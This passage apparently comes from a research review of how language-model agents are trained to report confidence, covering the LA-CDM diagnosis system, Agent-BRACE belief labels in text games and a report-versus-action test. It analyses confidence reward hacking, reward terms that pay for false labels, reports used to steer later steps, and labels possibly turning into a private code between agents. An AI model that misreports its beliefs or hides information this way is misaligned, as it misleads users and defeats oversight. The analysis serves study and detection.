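which is a correctness reward plus a weighted Brier score. With b = 1/2, it is exactly 1.5 times the reward with the Brier score at weight 1/3. The margin-separated reward is therefore either a familiar proper reward with a different weight or an improper one.

With equal coefficients, an honest model's expected reward is p + bp^2, so improving increases that reward even on hard questions. Unequal coefficients would distort the confidence reports but still wouldn't reward giving up.

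The method also improved the calibration of an agent that solves mathematics problems with code, reducing its ECE from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500 and from 0.69 to 0.57 on the harder AIME 2024 problems. In all of these experiments, the agent reports its confidence after its last tool call, so the report cannot change the question or the evidence the agent collects.

### Confidence that guides the next medical test

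In LA-CDM, a system for diagnosing patients, confidence reports influence the system's next step. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, used the records of 2,400 hospital patients who had one of four abdominal conditions. At each step, a "hypothesis agent" gives the most likely condition and its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. A "decision agent" receives both, then either requests another test, such as a blood panel or a CT scan, or gives the final diagnosis. Both agents are the same seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with different prompts.

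Training rotates between three objectives, with 100 steps for each:

- Reinforcement learning rewards the decision agent for a correct final diagnosis and subtracts the cost of the tests.
- Supervised learning trains the hypothesis agent to name the correct condition from whatever information is available.
- Reinforcement learning rewards each confidence report with a logarithmic score, based on whether that step's hypothesis was right.

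The last objective is close to per-turn credit, because the formula for a report's reward contains no later scores, test costs or final diagnosis.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues took this score from Rewarding Doubt. If the score also trained the choice of hypothesis, it could cause confidence reward hacking, in which the agent names unlikely conditions and reports low confidence in them. But the supervised objective trains the agent to choose the correct condition. The share of correct hypotheses rose from 75.7% to 81.9%, so the agent did not learn to name unlikely conditions.

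During the same training, the ECE of the confidence reports fell from 0.069 to 0.037. Some of this change may have come from the decision agent, which learned to request different tests and so gave the hypothesis agent different evidence. The paper gives no Brier score that would show whether the reports also became more informative.

The complete system became more accurate and cheaper to run:

| Method | Average accuracy over the four conditions | Average cost of tests |
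|---|---|---|
| LA-CDM before training | 64.5% | $1,522 |
| ReAct, a standard prompting method | 74.9% | $1,480 |
| LA-CDM after training | 81.3% | $1,296 |
| Same base model, trained on all available test results | 92.8% | $3,793 |

When Bani-Harouni and colleagues removed the hypothesis agent from a version without test costs, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 78.5%. The decision agent evidently benefits from receiving the hypothesis and its confidence, although the experiment doesn't separate their effects. In one failed case, the hypothesis agent quickly became very confident in the wrong condition, and the decision agent made its diagnosis too early.

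This makes LA-CDM a good setting for studying steering. The patient's true condition is fixed, so a confidence report cannot change whether the current hypothesis is right, but it can change which tests follow and therefore how hard it is to get later hypotheses right. Since both agents share weights, training the decision agent could also shift the confidence reports, even though that training doesn't reward them. Researchers could run the randomized test for steering by sometimes hiding the confidence from the decision agent, but Bani-Harouni and colleagues did not run it.

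### Stated beliefs about a game world

Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) developed *Agent-BRACE* for text-based games. It goes further by letting later rewards influence the confidence reports. At every step, a belief model lists claims about the game, such as where an exit leads or what the player is carrying, and gives each claim one of seven labels, from "confirmed" to "unknown". A separate policy model then chooses the next action from this list, the goal and the latest observation, without seeing the full history.

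The policy model earns 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The belief model's reward is the average of four parts, and a badly formatted list earns nothing:

- tracking, which rewards adding new facts and removing outdated ones;
- correctness, in which a larger language model compares the claims with the true state of the game and gives half credit if a claim is true but has the wrong label;
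- diversity, which is highest when the list uses all seven labels equally often;
- task success, which counts for less at later steps.

The diversity term, which is meant to stop the labels from collapsing to a single value, can reward false labels. Suppose the belief model lists seven true claims and can identify all of them as true. Labeling them all true scores 1 for correctness and 0 for diversity. If the model instead gives each claim a different label, one label is right and six get half credit, so correctness falls to 4/7, but diversity rises to 1 and the sum increases from 1 to about 1.57. Hathidara's term for keeping reports away from 0 and 1 has the same flaw.

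Because of the success part, the belief model's reward depends on what the policy does. If a list has ten claims, putting the wrong label on one true claim lowers correctness by 0.05. All parts have equal weight, so leaving diversity aside, a wrong label increases the total reward whenever it raises the discounted chance of success by more than 0.05. The model could learn to call an exit "possible" because that word makes the policy explore, regardless of the evidence.

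The belief model's labels were too cautious. Claims labelled "unknown" were true 68% of the time in the first steps of an episode and 54% in later ones, while "confirmed" claims were true at least 95% of the time. This fits the incentive from the diversity part, but a simpler explanation for some of it is that Singh and colleagues count "unknown" as a probability of 0, although their prompt defines it as having no evidence. A claim without evidence either way could easily be true half the time.

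This conversion also affects the Brier score, which improved from -0.40 at the start of an episode to -0.28 at step 14. Singh and colleagues describe the latter score as better than chance, but it is worse than the -0.25 a model would get by reporting 0.5 on every claim.

The reports were nevertheless useful for playing the games. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three kinds of game. All of these models trained on only one of the three:

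| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without stated beliefs | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Only the labels "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Belief model not trained with the policy | 51.3% | 56.7% |

Finer labels and joint training both raised the score, so the policy uses the information in the belief list. But the higher score doesn't show that the labels express the model's actual confidence. Joint training could also raise the score by turning the labels into a private code, in which "possible" comes to mean "go there next".

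### Comparing what a model reports with what it does

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, offer a way to find hidden information of this kind without access to a model's internal states. They give a model a medical case and ask for the probability that the patient has a condition. In a separate conversation, they give it the same case and ask it to choose an action.

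If a model's reported probability reflects everything it knows about whether a patient has a condition, its action should not help predict this any better. Suppose a model's beliefs are calibrated, at 0.75 for half the patients and 0.9 for the other half, but it always reports 0.9. If it recommends treatment only when its belief is above 0.8, then 90% of the patients it would treat have the condition, compared with 75% of the others, so its recommendation helps predict who has the condition even though its report is always the same.

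The test also checks whether higher reported probabilities shift the model towards actions that make more sense if the patient has the condition. Neither part of the test requires knowing how the model values different outcomes. Across four medical settings, Yamin and colleagues found that the models' actions contained information missing from their reported probabilities, although the difference was small for the strongest models.

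This test would detect a model that raises a range of beliefs to the same cutoff in its reports. It would miss a model that adds 0.1 to every belief, because the reports still distinguish the same cases, but expected calibration error (ECE) would detect that. ECE can miss errors that cancel out, so the two tests complement each other.

Neither is enough to detect steering, because a model gains nothing from a false report when it answers a separate question and the answer has no consequences. The prompt would have to specify who will see the report and what they will do with it, as in the randomized test described earlier.

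The table compares the trained systems in this section. MTCal is the only one in which a separate network, rather than the agent, produces the confidence.

| System | When it reports | What the report can change during training | Later reward that reaches the report | How the researchers checked the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCal | Every turn | Nothing | None | ECE by turn and Brier score; no incentive to misreport |
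| CAR | Once, with the final answer | Nothing | None | ECE, Brier score and AUROC; no test for misreporting |
| LA-CDM | Before every decision | Which tests follow and when the episode ends | None directly, but both agents share weights | ECE; no test for misreporting |
| Agent-BRACE | Every step | The next action, and so later observations and task success | Task success | Labels compared with a judge's verdicts; no test for misreporting among the ablations |
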